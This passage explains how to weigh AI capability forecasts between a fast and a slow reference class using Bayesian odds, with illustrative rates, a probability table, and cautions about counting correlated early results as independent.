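A forecaster who can't settle the choice of class by argument can give some weight to both classes and let the results shift it. Suppose AI capability forecasts have a 50% chance of belonging to a fast class, like forecasts about solar cells in the 2010s, and a 50% chance of belonging to a slow class, like forecasts about fusion. Suppose also that results come earlier than forecast 50% of the time in the fast class and 20% of the time in the slow class. An early result is then 2.5 times as likely in the fast class. These rates are invented, but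 the method works with any others. If *k* is the number of independent early results:

odds of the fast class = starting odds × 2.5*ᵏ*

The starting odds are 1 to 1. One early result raises them to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Four independent early results raise them to about 39 to 1, or 98%.

| Independent early results | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
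| 1 | 71% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 81% |

The four early AI results from the 2022 tournament shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one result, the probability is 71%. The mathematical proofs of 2026 add some evidence, because they came from newer models and concerned much harder problems. But they also came from language models, so they should not count as two more independent results.

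Results that don't come early are evidence for the slow class. They happen 50% of the time in the fast class and 80% of the time in the slow one, so each multiplies the odds of the fast class by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After one early result and one that was not early, the probability of the fast class would be 61%.

The calculation also has to use comparable forecasts. The same AI result can come earlier than a superforecaster predicted and later than Elon Musk predicted, so mixing their forecasts would produce a result that mostly reflects who made them. Delays to robotaxis and drugs belong in a separate calculation for deployment forecasts.

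Mistakenly counting related results as independent changes the next forecast only modestly. If the fast class has a probability of 71%, the chance that another result comes early is 0.71 × 50% + 0.29 × 20%, or about 41%. If the fast class has a probability of 98%, that chance is about 49%. The probability of the slow class changes much more, falling from 29% to 2%. A government might reasonably prepare for slow progress at 29% and ignore it at 2%.
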